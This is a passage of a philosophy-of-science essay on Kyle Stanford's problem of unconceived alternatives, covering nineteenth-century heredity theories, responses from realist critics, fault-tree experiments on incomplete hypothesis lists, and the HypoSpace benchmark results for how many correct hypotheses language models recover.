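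He then argued that a germ that develops contributes little to later generations. In his letter to Darwin, he called such a germ passive and said that the latent ones went on multiplying. He used this idea to explain why some diseases skip a generation. In his view, when a disease breaks out, nearly all its germs have developed, so few are left to affect the next generation. These few then multiply in their latent state until the disease can break out again. He gave much the same explanation for why exceptionally gifted people sometimes have unexceptional children.

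He missed the possibility that the same hereditary elements could both help build the body and pass on copies of themselves, with effects that depend on the other elements present. In modern genetics, a gene that contributes to a person's eye colour is not used up, so the person can still pass it on. A disease can skip a generation when a child inherits the gene for it along with another version of the gene that masks its effect.

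The main evidence that Galton overlooked this possibility is how he argued. He told Darwin that he had "logically" deduced his results from four postulates, among them that each of the body's many units grows from a separate germ and that undeveloped germs survive and multiply. But those postulates do not imply that developed germs become barren. Someone who had considered the alternative would have had to give a reason for rejecting it, and Galton gave none. This is weaker evidence than Darwin's letter, because a writer can leave out an idea he has considered.

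Galton's theory also complicates the case of Darwin. The statistician Karl Pearson, Galton's friend and biographer, argued in *Life of Francis Galton* that Galton had discovered the continuity of the germ-plasm but lost the credit because of his terminology and his not being a professional biologist. Pearson also thought that Galton's respect for Darwin kept him from rejecting acquired inheritance altogether. If Pearson was right, Galton had conceived the main alternative to pangenesis within seven years of its publication, and biologists were slow to take it up partly for social reasons.

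### Weismann's germ-plasm

The German zoologist August Weismann developed his theory in the 1880s and early 1890s, when biologists knew much more about cells. They could watch chromosomes under the microscope and had good reason to think the hereditary material was in the nucleus. Weismann doubted that parents pass on acquired changes. He cut off the tails of mice for several generations, and their young still grew normal tails.

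Weismann proposed that a hereditary substance, the *germ-plasm*, passes from one generation to the next through the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and that changes to the rest of the body do not affect it. This was a thoroughly common-cause theory. To explain how one fertilised egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin, he supposed that the embryo's cells divide up the hereditary material as they multiply, so that a muscle cell ends up with only the part that makes a cell into muscle.

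Biologists now think that nearly every cell keeps the full set of genes and that cells differ because different genes are active in them. Weismann reasoned that cells with the same hereditary material would have to be the same, so different kinds of cell must contain different material. That inference fails if a cell can hold hereditary material it does not use. Because Weismann argued so directly from differences between cells to differences in their material, Stanford concludes that Weismann had not conceived of this possibility.

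That conclusion is plausible for Weismann's early work but harder to defend for his mature theory. In 1889 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries proposed that every nucleus contains the complete set of hereditary particles and that only some become active in each cell. Weismann discussed and rejected this theory in his 1892 book on the germ-plasm, so by then he was aware of the alternative.

### Whether biologists were taken in

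Novick and Scholl accept Stanford's claim that Darwin missed the common-cause theory, but they deny that biologists in general made the same mistake. Darwin believed in pangenesis more firmly than he admitted in print, while his colleagues were much less impressed by it. In 1868 he told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if the theory was "stillborn", he felt sure someone else would one day revive it under another name.

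The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that pangenesis brought together more facts than any earlier theory and thought it might lead to great discoveries. But he complained that everything in it was an inference, since nobody had shown that gemmules exist or can survive circulation and multiply. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino similarly listed its unknown elements, in what Darwin considered the best critique he had seen. *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) adds that Darwin first formulated the theory in the 1840s and that it did not fit the new science of cells by the time he published it. That is a reason to doubt that pangenesis was ever well confirmed.

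Weismann's kind of theory met similar resistance. In 1911 the geneticist Arend Hagedoorn agreed that living hereditary particles would fit the facts but objected that biologists had invented them for that purpose. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on fruit fly heredity, warned in 1919 that such particles could explain anything if theorists could give them whatever properties they needed.

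Novick and Scholl think these critics were applying an old standard, the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal. Before using a cause to explain something, scientists should show that it exists and can produce the effect, without relying on how much it would explain. Calvin Bridges, who worked with Morgan, came close to meeting this standard for chromosomes. When white-eyed female flies mate with red-eyed males, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white. Bridges found that the few white-eyed daughters had received both of their mother's X chromosomes and none from their father. They had the same parents as the normal flies, so he could attribute the difference in eye colour to the X chromosomes.

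Biologists applied much the same standard to DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that an extract of DNA could give harmless bacteria the capsule that makes a related strain dangerous, and that the bacteria passed the capsule on to their descendants. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. Researchers showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein stopped the extract from working, and they eventually reduced the protein in the extract to at most 0.02 per cent. One critic still suggested that the DNA might merely be protecting an active protein. Experiments like these do not eliminate unconceived alternatives, as Novick and Scholl admit, but they do narrow the alternatives down to contaminants and mechanisms that researchers can look for.

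Stanford can reply that Lewes and Delpino, who doubted pangenesis, did not think of the common-cause theory either. Scientists can have a bad lot of theories whether or not anyone believes the best one. But Stanford concludes that eliminative inference leads scientists to accept theories they should not believe. If most biologists never accepted pangenesis, the episode shows that they had a bad lot, but not that they drew a bad inference from it.

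The cases are also a small sample, from one field within about 25 years. Stanford makes only a small concession when he says that this series of episodes may go "a considerable distance". All three theories explained a great deal but made few successful new predictions. The best candidate for one is Weismann's prediction that eggs and sperm receive only half of the parent cell's hereditary material, but the Belgian biologist Edouard van Beneden had already observed this in a parasitic worm. A realist who believes only theories with a strong record of prediction could say she would have believed none of the three.

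### Theories that nobody could have conceived

Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, think Stanford's argument suits his biological cases better than physics. They distinguish alternatives that scientists could have conceived at the time from those they could not have. Stanford describes the unconceived alternatives as serious even by the standards of their day, which suggests that scientists could have conceived them.

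Special relativity does not fit this description if the accepted theory is Newton's. According to Buonocore and colleagues, Einstein needed several things that Newton's contemporaries lacked. One was the idea that all frames of reference in uniform motion are equivalent, which physicists formulated clearly only in the 1880s. Another was Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light in moving water. Einstein also drew on David Hume and Ernst Mach for the view that physical concepts must have a basis in experience. It seems odd to say that Newton's contemporaries failed to come up with the theory because they lacked imagination.

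The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes the related point, which Buonocore and colleagues take up, that scientists often develop a new theory because the old one has run into trouble. The evidence may leave the choice between the two open for a few years, but then further results decide it.

These points weaken Stanford's diagnosis more than his conclusion. A theory that nobody could have conceived in 1700 was still missing from the lot, and Newtonians who believed they had found the true theory of space and time were still wrong. The problem is worse if some alternatives are out of reach, since scientists cannot find them just by trying harder. But Buonocore and colleagues are right that the failure to conceive such alternatives is due largely to the state of knowledge, which matters because Stanford's induction is supposed to concern scientists' abilities.

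### Laudan's induction and Stanford's

An older historical argument against realism, the *pessimistic induction*, is usually associated with the philosopher Larry Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981). The argument is that many past theories were successful but turned out to be false, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, so today's successful theories are probably false too.

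Realists often reply that today's theories are more precise, broader and more impressive in their predictions than the old ones, so they may not be overturned as the old ones were. Stanford thinks his argument avoids this reply because it is an induction about theorists rather than theories. Better theories do not show that theorists have become better at thinking of every serious alternative. Similarly, a chess player may find a stronger move than her predecessors did without being any better at ruling out even stronger moves.

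Some philosophers see less difference between Stanford's argument and the pessimistic induction. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes Stanford's argument as underdetermination combined with a historical argument of the same form as the pessimistic induction. Buonocore and colleagues argue that if background knowledge determines which theories people can conceive, Stanford's induction is about theories after all.

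Stanford's argument and Laudan's use different evidence. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, points out that Stanford cannot use theories whose successors somebody had already conceived, or theories that scientists did not reach by eliminating alternatives. Ptolemy's astronomy, an example of the first kind, supports Laudan's argument because it was successful and false. Stanford cannot use it because Aristarchus had proposed that the earth goes round the sun some four centuries earlier, so astronomers had rejected the idea, not failed to think of it. Frost-Arnold concludes that Stanford gives up some of the strongest historical evidence against realism.

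### What history adds to the bad-lot objection

Van Fraassen asked for a reason to think that the truth is in the lot. Many realists felt entitled to ignore the request until somebody produced an actual rival. As the philosopher Philip Kitcher put it, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Stanford offers evidence that serious rivals exist even though nobody can name them. Similarly, an editor who has found errors in each of an author's last ten books can reasonably expect errors in the eleventh before reading it.

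How much this lowers the probability of a theory depends on how many rivals there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.8 chance that the accepted theory H has exactly one unconceived rival that is incompatible with it and just as probable. If there is such a rival, H has a probability of at most 0.5. Even if H is certain to be true when there is no rival, its overall probability is at most

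0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If there were three such rivals instead of one, each incompatible with the others, H would have a probability of at most 0.25 when they exist, and the overall limit would fall to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. H would then probably be false, whereas with one rival it may still be more likely true than false.

So it matters whether the history of science supports the weak or the strong reading of the bad-lot objection. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) attributes to Stanford the strong conclusion that our best fundamental theories are probably false. His premises more clearly support suspending judgement, because he argues that there are typically serious alternatives but does not say how many. The calculation also assumes that equally well-supported theories are equally probable. Someone who found one of them much more plausible to begin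 with could reject that assumption.

### Which theories to believe

Stanford does not doubt every conclusion that people reach by elimination. The householder and a mechanic who traces a fault to a worn belt both know the usual causes of what they see. The danger is greatest in what he calls remote domains, where things are too small, too distant, too fast or too slow for people to perceive. He thinks it threatens many central scientific beliefs, including that nothing travels faster than light, that spiders and humans share an ancestor, and that life began with self-replicating molecules in a chemical soup.

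For these domains he recommends a form of *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are tools for dealing with the world, which we can use without believing all their claims. An engineer can use general relativity to correct the clocks on navigation satellites without believing that space and time are curved. Lewes similarly welcomed pangenesis as a guide to research but refused to accept it as an explanation.

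Stanford's instrumentalism differs in scope from van Fraassen's constructive empiricism because he asks how scientists reached a belief rather than whether people can observe its subject. The common ancestor of spiders and humans may well have been large enough to see, but biologists have to infer that it existed. Conversely, Stanford accepts things visible only through a microscope, since people can check the microscope on objects just large enough to see without it. Novick and Scholl object that these seem to be the only unobservable things he endorses, which brings him closer to van Fraassen than he intends.

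Stanford also trusts what he calls *projective* inference, in which scientists take a cause they already know and apply it to a new case. Researchers can watch animal remains decay and become buried, and can recreate some of these processes in a laboratory, so they can infer that similar processes produced fossils long ago. Novick and Scholl reply that projection also involves elimination, because different causes can have the same effect. Trampling can scratch a bone, but a palaeontologist who attributes a scratch to trampling still has to rule out teeth, stone tools and any cause she has not thought of.

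## Whether past failures to conceive rivals tell against present science

Even if Stanford is right about Darwin, Galton and Weismann, his new induction fails if today's scientists differ from their predecessors in some way that matters, or if these three are an unrepresentative sample.

### More scientists and better methods

Science has grown greatly since Darwin's time, and its methods have improved. The realist philosopher Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, calls Stanford's argument the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it. According to *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022), Devitt, Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith all object that today's theories are much better confirmed than those of the distant past. Devitt also holds, in *Realism/Anti-Realism*, that realists need to believe only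 in the unobservable things that are essential to thoroughly tested theories, and can stay agnostic about speculation at the frontiers of science.

Since Stanford's induction is about theorists rather than theories, Godfrey-Smith also considers the communities in which scientists work. He argues that eliminating rivals works well only in a community of a decent size with the right incentives, and that today's scientists are far more numerous and better connected than those of the nineteenth century.

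Stanford (2015) answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that some improvement would not be enough, because a community would have to come close to exhausting the serious alternatives before it could ignore the rest. He also thinks that science has become worse at conceiving new theories. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers lived on private wealth, a patron's support or another job, so they could ignore what other researchers thought of their ideas. Once research became a profession, their livelihoods depended on their colleagues' opinion. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research through grants for specific projects, which other scientists review. Researchers then had to persuade their colleagues before they could start a project, whereas earlier professionals had to impress them with results. Thomas Kuhn had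 argued that revolutionary ideas tend to come from the young and from newcomers to a field, but research also moved into large projects and laboratories where junior scientists mostly work on their seniors' ideas.

Figures from the US National Institutes of Health fit this account. The median age at which researchers with a PhD first led a project funded by one of its grants rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of its competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17 per cent in 2003. In a survey at a Texas cancer centre, 31.4 per cent of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their data did not support it.

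Stanford also cites experiments on reviewers. Michael Mahoney found in 1977 that referees gave higher marks for methodology to manuscripts that agreed with their presumed theoretical views. In 2000, Resch and colleagues found that reviewers of fictitious medical studies rated those supporting conventional treatments above those supporting unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. Better communication may not help either, because in Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, researchers who share more information agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

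Disappointed applicants will call any funding system conservative, so Stanford puts more weight on complaints from the people who run these systems. Raynard Kington, while acting director of the National Institutes of Health, said that the agency's funding system was very good at ruling out bad research but probably discouraged research that would transform a field.

Most of this evidence concerns how institutions treat unorthodox ideas that someone has already had. A proposal that reviewers reject is a conceived alternative, though it may never become a serious theory if nobody can afford to develop it. The ages of grant-holders may have risen for other reasons, such as longer training. Darwin and Galton were the kind of independent gentlemen who could think as they pleased, yet on Stanford's account they still overlooked important alternatives.

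Stanford concedes that today's scientific communities are almost certainly better at testing and applying theories, and that it is hard to weigh their growing conservatism against their growing size and diversity. He gives good reason to doubt that the growth of science has by itself solved the problem of unconceived alternatives. His claim that the problem has got worse is less secure, because nobody has counted how many serious alternatives scientists conceived in each period.

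### Failures of individuals and of communities

Forber and Godfrey-Smith also object that Stanford's evidence is mostly about three individuals. Ruhmkorff (2011) develops the point in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, noting that other scientists soon thought of what each of the three had missed.

A scientific community can be likely to think of an alternative even when each of its members is unlikely to. If each of 100 scientists has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of a certain alternative, and they think independently, the chance that at least one of them will is 99.4 per cent. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. If the 100 scientists amount to only ten independent thinkers, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. So it matters whether Stanford is right about conservatism.

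In his book, Stanford replied instead that the range of serious alternatives seems to have no definite limits, so a community could search for any finite time without exhausting it. Ruhmkorff points out that this is a claim about how many alternatives there are, whereas Stanford's evidence is about how good people are at finding them. That people are bad at noticing tigers doesn't mean there are probably always tigers nearby.

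One critic of Stanford argues that the historical cases cannot settle how many alternatives there are, because they are a biased sample. Stanford can count a theory as having had an unconceived rival once scientists have replaced it. But realists cannot cite a current theory as a case with no such rivals, because whether it has any is the point in dispute. The cases also include series of successive theories about the same phenomena, and at most one theory in each series can be true.

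What past failures show depends heavily on how many serious alternatives there are. Imagine that a field has exactly six serious theories, one of them true, and that scientists try them in random order. If the first five fail, the sixth must be true. If there are 600 serious theories instead, five failures raise the chance that the next one is true only from 1 in 600 to 1 in 595. Ruhmkorff concludes that if serious alternatives are scarce, past failures suggest that science is now on the right track.

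However, the failures are also evidence about how many theories there are. If there were six theories, the first five would all be false one time in six, compared with 99 per cent of the time if there were 600. Someone who at first considered the two numbers equally likely should therefore give the smaller one a probability of about 14 per cent after five failures. So a long run of failures in one field supports Stanford's view of that field. It is weaker evidence about science as a whole, because a historian who looked through 30 fields with six theories each would expect to find about five in which the first five theories were all false.

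Stanford might also say that even if a community will eventually find every serious alternative, its members cannot know whether they have done so yet. Ruhmkorff gives the example of an investment manager with 999 successful portfolios and one failure. Her clients can reasonably trust her because they know how reliable she is, even though any of them might own the next portfolio to fail. Nobody has comparable figures for scientific communities. Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford therefore has no case for distrusting present theories, but he admits that realists still need to give a reason to think that serious unconceived alternatives are unlikely, as van Fraassen had asked them to do.

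### Parts of theories that survive

Chakravartty thinks it would be foolish to deny that scientists typically fail to conceive of later theories. He argues that realists can accept this, because parts of a theory may be true even if scientists later replace it. Realists already give this answer to the pessimistic induction, so he calls Stanford's argument a red herring that poses no new problem for them.

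Stanford replies that realists must be able to identify the lasting parts in advance. In hindsight, people judge which parts of an old theory were true by comparing it with the present one, and they naturally credit its success to the same parts. Scientists deciding what to believe today have no later theory to compare with. Chakravartty agrees and adds that scientists may still discard parts of theories that have survived until now, so survival so far doesn't prove that a part is true.

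Chakravartty's test is whether people know enough about a property's causes and effects to manipulate it in highly systematic ways. J. J. Thomson, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge, and physicists could use charged things to produce predictable effects. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an ether that fills space. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much passes through. Chakravartty thinks realists could have picked out these equations in advance, because people could use them to control the intensity and direction of light.

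Chakravartty's test meets Stanford's demand for one that scientists can apply now, but it is not always clear how much of a belief passes. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin could reliably charge and discharge objects, and he thought that a negatively charged object was short of an electrical fluid. His experiments gave him good reason to believe that there were two opposite states of charge, but not that one of them was a shortage of fluid. To apply the test, he would have had to separate these beliefs, which may be hard before anyone has thought of another account of charge.

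Chakravartty holds that belief comes in degrees, and that realists should believe most firmly in the properties that people can best control. He adds that the theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann do badly on this test, so a careful realist would never have been very committed to them. Stanford considers it a hollow victory if realists can keep only parts of theories, since they would have to give up much of what science seems to tell us. But realists who keep only parts of theories, such as the belief in negative charge, still believe in something nobody can see.

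### A mixed record

Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford against the charge that his argument is a red herring. If scientists usually cannot think of every serious alternative, that helps explain why they have so often had to replace their theories. The pessimistic induction is based on those replacements but does not explain them. Magnus denies, however, that Stanford's argument supports antirealism about science in general.

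Magnus distinguishes *wholesale* arguments, about scientific theories in general, from *retail* arguments, about specific kinds of claims. Stanford sometimes writes as if he had a wholesale argument, for example when he says that the problem of unconceived alternatives affects virtually all fundamental theories of remote domains. When he is more careful, he restricts the argument to conclusions that scientists reach by elimination without good reason to think they have considered all the serious alternatives. Magnus accepts this retail version, which requires us to examine each theory separately.

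Magnus doubts that we can estimate a theory's chance of resting on unsafe eliminations from the proportion of other theories that do. Even if 90 per cent of the theories examined did, an unexamined theory might not have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, because theories differ too much. Scientists rely on elimination for different reasons in different fields, and what stops them from considering every alternative varies even more. An insurer would make the same mistake if she estimated the risk of fire in a stone farmhouse from the average for all buildings, including fireworks factories.

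Stanford could instead generalise within a single field, such as the study of light, where physicists have replaced one fundamental theory with another several times. The cases would then be more alike but far fewer.

### Which alternatives count

*Thinning the Jungle*, a June 2025 article, still states Stanford's problem in terms of serious alternatives, but philosophers disagree about what makes an alternative serious.

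Magnus gives the example of special relativity in 1785. Physicists had observed only objects that move much more slowly than light, for which relativity and Newton's mechanics make nearly the same predictions. Even at the earth's orbital speed, relativity predicts that a clock slows by only about five parts in a billion. So the evidence was compatible with relativity, but Magnus argues that it did not support the two theories equally, because relativity would have been a fantasy by the standards of the time.

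Stanford counts an alternative as serious if scientists later accept it. Magnus objects that whether an alternative is serious depends on what people know at the time. If people woke up outside a computer simulation, they would come to accept that they had been living in one, but we can still reasonably dismiss the idea today because we have had no such experience.

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* compares three ways of deciding which alternatives are relevant. If an alternative must have a reasonable objective probability, overturned theories do not qualify, since the things they posited, such as phlogiston, never existed. That leaves the present theory, or something close to it, as the only relevant alternative that past scientists in each field missed. The result is the same if present scientists judge which alternatives are plausible. If past scientists are the judges,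 more theories may qualify, but historians have to work out what those scientists would have thought of theories they never saw.

Darwin's reply to Galton is rare direct evidence that even contemporaries who knew each other well could disagree about whether an alternative was plausible.

A theory may also look implausible only because nobody has thought of the other ideas it needs. When Aristarchus proposed that the earth moves, nobody could explain why people do not feel it moving. One could therefore say that the unconceived alternative was the moving earth together with a new account of motion. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* accepts this as a partial defence of Stanford, as long as the extra ideas are not too remote from the evidence of the time. But if one also adds evidence that scientists found only later, almost any hypothesis, including Descartes's demon, becomes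 plausible.

In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample (2015) reports two replies from Stanford. One is that he chose scientists from a narrow period who shared a similar background. The other is that if past scientists failed to conceive an alternative because of something about their time, something about our own time may be limiting us in the same way.

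The second reply gives a good reason for caution but does not fully answer Magnus. Physicists in 1785 may have been unable to conceive of relativity and still have had more evidence for Newton's mechanics than for relativity. To show that our evidence supports an unconceived theory as well as it supports our own, Stanford needs past cases in which the evidence was balanced between the accepted theory and a later one that no one had yet conceived. The heredity cases are better candidates than relativity, although Darwin did not think the evidence was balanced.

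### Unconceived objections in philosophy

Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, applies Stanford's method to philosophy. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by whether it can converse like a person. Ned Block later objected that a machine could pass such a test merely by looking up stored replies. Mizrahi lists several such cases and infers that present philosophers are probably also failing to think of serious objections to their favourite theories. He then argues:

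1. If Stanford's induction is a good argument, so is the parallel induction about philosophers.
2. If the parallel induction is a good argument, we should not believe present philosophical theories.
3. Antirealism, the view that we should not believe that present scientific theories are approximately true, is a philosophical theory.
4. So if Stanford's induction is a good argument, we should not believe antirealism.

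An antirealist might answer that antirealism is a scientific theory, because it rests on historical evidence. Mizrahi replies that, by Stanford's own induction, we should then not believe antirealism. This part of Mizrahi's argument fails because the induction applies only to theories that scientists reach by eliminating rivals, and Stanford reaches his conclusion by generalising from past cases.

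The parallel induction is harder to dismiss, but it also threatens realism, which is a philosophical theory. Mizrahi answers that realists reject Stanford's induction and so need not accept the parallel one. However, the parallel induction has its own evidence. A realist may reject Stanford's induction because scientific instruments have improved, but better instruments are no reason to think that philosophers have become better at anticipating objections.

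Even if Mizrahi's argument works, it shows only that we should not believe antirealism, not that we should believe our scientific theories. Someone could suspend judgement about both and still not believe the theories that Stanford doubts. The argument does give Stanford a reason to hold his own view tentatively.

### What scientists ought to do

Sample proposes a different use for the historical cases. He thinks these cases trouble people because we expect scientists to reason independently of their time and culture. He draws on the philosopher Richard Feldman's idea that people's roles give them duties, even ones they cannot fulfil. For example, a doctor ought to weigh every possible treatment for a patient even if long hours keep her from thinking clearly.

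Sample suggests that scientists ought not to believe a theory just because it is the last one left, if they lack others only because something about their situation keeps them from thinking of any. On this reading, Darwin cannot be defended by saying that his circumstances kept him from conceiving a common-cause theory. Sample compares this to the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling's criticism of research that relied on male-centred values. Fausto-Sterling can say that the researchers should have thought differently without showing that they could have.

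This explains how someone can criticise past scientists without claiming that they could have conceived the alternative. We cannot infer from it whether present theories are true, since a scientist can fail in her duty and still be right. She also could not fulfil a duty to escape every limitation of her time. Sample allows that we might decide to revise such duties. A more practical duty would be to report which rivals she considered, how hard she looked for others, and which assumptions limited her search.

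### Where the historical record matters most

Past failures to conceive rivals count most strongly against a present theory when scientists accept it mainly because they have found nothing better, cannot manipulate the things it describes, and have already replaced several earlier theories of the same subject with ones that nobody had conceived when scientists accepted the earlier ones. Dark energy, which cosmologists propose to explain why the universe's expansion is accelerating, meets at least the first two conditions. Magnus thinks even committed realists should be cautious about it.

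Stanford also counts the existence of genes among the beliefs in doubt, but past failures to conceive rivals are weaker evidence here. Darwin inferred gemmules from what they would explain. Biologists today may still have much to learn about how genes work, but they have a different kind of evidence that DNA carries hereditary information, because they can change a particular stretch of it and observe the effect on an organism and its offspring. Magnus makes a similar point about the common ancestor of spiders and humans. He doubts that biologists need a risky elimination of rival hypotheses to infer that it existed, since it is one more prehistoric creature and Stanford accepts inferences about others.

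The record can also cast more doubt on one claim of a theory than on another. Stanford counts the claim that gravity bends the light of distant stars among the beliefs he considers doubtful. Magnus replies that astronomers have observed the sun bending starlight during eclipses, and that the sun is a typical star, so they can infer that other stars do the same. The claim that light bends because space and time are curved is more open to doubt, since physicists have already had to replace Newton's very successful account of gravity.

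## Measuring how many hypotheses people and language models overlook

Stanford can show that past scientists overlooked an alternative only if somebody thought of it later. In an experiment, researchers can know from the start which hypotheses are missing. They can remove some from a list and see whether people allow for the missing ones, or ask a person or a language model to produce the list and count how many of its hypotheses appear.

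### People judging an incomplete list

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how people judge why cars fail to start, which they describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic et al., 1980). They showed college students a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six branches of specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals or an empty tank, and a seventh branch for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

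Two other groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three branches. The instructions told every group that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. The average estimates, in per cent, were:

| | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
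| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

"All other problems" is a catch-all hypothesis, so it should take on the probability of any branches the researchers remove. Its probability should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 per cent on the first pruned tree and to 61.1 per cent on the second. The students gave it only about 16 per cent of the missing probability in the first case and 28 per cent in the second, and spread the rest over the other branches still shown.

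In van Fraassen's terms, the students compared the listed causes consistently but overestimated the chance that the true cause was on the list. Students who saw the first pruned tree and students who saw the full tree both gave the battery half of the total probability they assigned to the pruned tree's three listed branches. But that total was 86 per cent in the pruned-tree group and 53 per cent in the full-tree group. The second pruned tree was a bad lot for most starting failures, since the full-tree group gave its three listed branches only 39 per cent. The students who saw that pruned tree gave them 77 per cent.

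Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made a similar mistake. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5 per cent, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students only 16 per cent, though the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people.

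In a second study, students who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. So an incomplete list can make people underestimate a danger as well as misjudge its causes. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

The figures for what people "should" have said come from other people's estimates, not records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people's answers depend on which causes they see, but not which answers are right. The full tree might also have left out an important cause.

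### Why the missing causes get too little

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to *availability*, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. They summarise it as "out of sight, out of mind". But there are other possible explanations. Someone who sees no ignition branch might count a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem, or might trust whoever drew the tree to have included all the main causes.

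*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tests all three explanations. The researchers varied how credible the cover story was, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. They found that availability was a problem in general, and ambiguous categories made it worse. People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but these accounted for none of the effect.

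The five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) suggest a further cause. People seem to start by giving each listed category an equal probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. If so, splitting a category in two will raise the total probability they give it. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

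A tendency to give categories equal shares cannot fully explain the result of the car experiment. On the full tree, someone who gave every category the same share would give a total of 57 per cent to "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. On the pruned tree, she would give "all other problems" 25 per cent, a drop of 32 points. The students' estimates fell by 33 points, from 46.8 to 14.0 per cent, even though they were far from treating the categories equally. They probably also failed to think of some of the missing causes.

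### Counting the hypotheses a model produces

The car experiment measures how much probability people leave for missing hypotheses, but not how many hypotheses they could have come up with themselves. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measure this for language models. They set problems with several correct answers, list every correct answer in advance, and ask a model for as many proposals as there are answers. The problems are of three kinds:

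- In the causal task, the model learns which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs one part, and proposes diagrams of arrows that would produce this pattern. Suppose disturbing A affects B and C, and disturbing B affects only C. The arrows could run from A to B and from B to C, with or without another arrow straight from A to C.
- In the 3D task, the model sees which squares of a grid have blocks on them, looking from above, and proposes how high each stack is. If three squares have blocks and a stack can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 answers.
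- In the Boolean task, the model learns whether the offspring of certain parents have a trait, and proposes formulas that connect the parents' traits with the offspring's. If all it knows is that the offspring has the trait when both parents do, then "mother and father", "mother or father" and plain "mother" all fit.

Chen and colleagues report three measures. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the observations. *Uniqueness* is the share that differ from every earlier proposal, whether or not they fit. *Recovery*, or coverage, is the share of all correct answers that the model finds. For example, a model might make ten proposals for a problem with ten correct answers. Eight of the proposals are correct, but three of those repeat earlier ones, and the other two are wrong in different ways. The model's validity is 80 per cent, its uniqueness 70 per cent and its recovery 50 per cent.

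A test that asks for a single answer measures only something like validity. The strongest models Chen and colleagues tested would have looked perfect on such a test of the causal task. When there were 160 valid graphs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed only valid graphs but recovered just 71.2, 72.4 and 57.7 per cent of the 160. On a 3D problem with 125 valid answers, they again made only valid proposals but recovered 75.2, 64.8 and 79.2 per cent of the answers.

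These three models had found nearly all the answers to the smaller problems. The Boolean task was harder for every model, as the following percentages show:

| Model | Recovery, causal task with six parts | Validity, hardest Boolean task | Uniqueness, hardest Boolean task | Recovery, hardest Boolean task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 65.1 | 49.9 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 52.2 | 48.9 | 47.4 |
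| Grok-4 | 99.8 | 40.6 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 68.1 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 66.6 | 14.3 | 11.0 |

On the hardest Boolean task, GPT-4o had the highest validity but nearly the lowest recovery, because it kept proposing the same few correct formulas. The stronger models missed correct formulas for several reasons, including proposing formulas that broke the task's rules or did not fit the observations.

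Chen and colleagues also tested the models on real data from experiments in which biologists had disabled six yeast genes singly and in pairs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every hypothesis that fitted the results. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7 per cent, and the other three models produced no valid hypotheses. All the percentages are multiples of one seventh, so the complete list probably had only seven entries, too few to show whether the best models would miss hypotheses on a longer list from real biology.

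### Why more attempts may find little

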